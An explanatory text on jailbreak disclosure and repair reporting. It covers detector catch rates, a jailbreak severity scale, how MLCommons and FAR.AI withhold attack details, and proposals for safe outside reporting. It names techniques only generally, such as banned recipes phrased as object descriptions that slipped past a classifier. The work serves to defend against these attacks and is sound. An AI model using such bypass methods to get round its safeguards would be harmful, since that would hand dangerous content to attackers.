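A report on a repair should give the versions and dates, a general description of the mechanism, the layer that missed the attack, and the change the developer made. It should also give the catch rate for each mechanism before and after the repair, at a stated false-positive rate. An overall measure such as AUROC isn't enough. The detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had average AUROCs as high as 0.962, but when false positives were limited to about 1%, no detector based on internal activations caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

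Readers also need to know how serious the attack was. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Graders score how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easily attackers could find it. The total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. It would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would get a 0 today because every scanner detects it.

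The exact prompts, reusable templates and code should stay private. The public entry for Cruet might read:

> Cruet 2.3 often missed banned recipes written as descriptions of objects. The classifier received the full text but scored it too low. We retrained it on harmful and harmless examples. It now catches 93 of 100 such requests from a tester whose work we did not use in training, up from 41. It flags 4 of 100 harmless requests in the same format. We have withheld the prompts.

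### Two ways of withholding attacks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* withholds its prompts from both developers and the public. MLCommons tells developers in general terms how their safeguards fail, but it doesn't identify the attacks, release the code or disclose the judge's component models. It retains the complete evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attack code. MLCommons wants to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training on the test.

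MLCommons also withholds each model's results for individual subjects, such as violent crime, because it can't yet give reliable margins of error. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that such results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and it expects to publish them in later versions.

FAR.AI publishes results for each model and domain but redacts details of the successful jailbreaks. Before releasing the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues gave the frontier companies an unredacted version so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can also request that version.

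FAR.AI's approach is better for a weakness in a product that people are using, because the developer needs the details to repair it quickly. But a company can block the attacks it has received and do better on the next test without repairing the mechanism. MLCommons' approach protects the test but gives developers less information. This matters less for the models MLCommons tested, which all had downloadable weights, because nobody can repair every copy of such a model. A tester could combine the two approaches by giving the developer half of the variants for each mechanism and keeping the other half for the retest.

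### How outsiders can report a jailbreak

FAR.AI could share its findings because it already knew people at the companies. Most outside researchers have no such contacts, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak. Many companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. The programmes that accept them usually require a broad non-disclosure agreement, and the companies grade submissions by rules that outsiders can't see. Testing for harmful answers may also break a company's terms of use, so researchers can't be sure they are legally protected.

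In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google directs users to feedback buttons in its products and says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Repairing Fable 5 took less than three weeks but increased false alarms, which gives each side some support.

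The main channel for reporting biological jailbreaks of Claude is Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which runs all year and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic alone decides the size of each reward. Researchers apply through HackerOne and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that they take part, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it.

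Keeping an attack secret is sensible while it still works, but much harder to justify after the repair, especially if the same attack works on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements don't clearly allow researchers to warn that company. They prefer Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which pays nothing but is open to anyone without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers who use it can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

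They ask companies to make four changes now:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to prompts and harmful answers, with exceptions for warning governments and other affected companies;
- publish the rules for grading severity, ideally with an independent appeal;
- accept reports all year, on every serious kind of harm;
- share jailbreak data and repairs with each other regularly.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and set a deadline after which the researcher may publish. It would also pay rewards and publish how long each company takes to repair flaws. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, had already called for a similar centre, standard report forms and legal protection for researchers. Software security has had such a coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1988.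 In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, although it can only lead to repairs if the AI companies respond.

Some outside testers set their own disclosure rules. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the research organisation Transluce warns developers about universal jailbreaks before publishing them, but treats most other flaws in a model's behaviour separately. A small developer can make it easier to report flaws by publishing a contact address that a person reads, promising not to ban or sue people who report in good faith, and giving a date after which they may publish.
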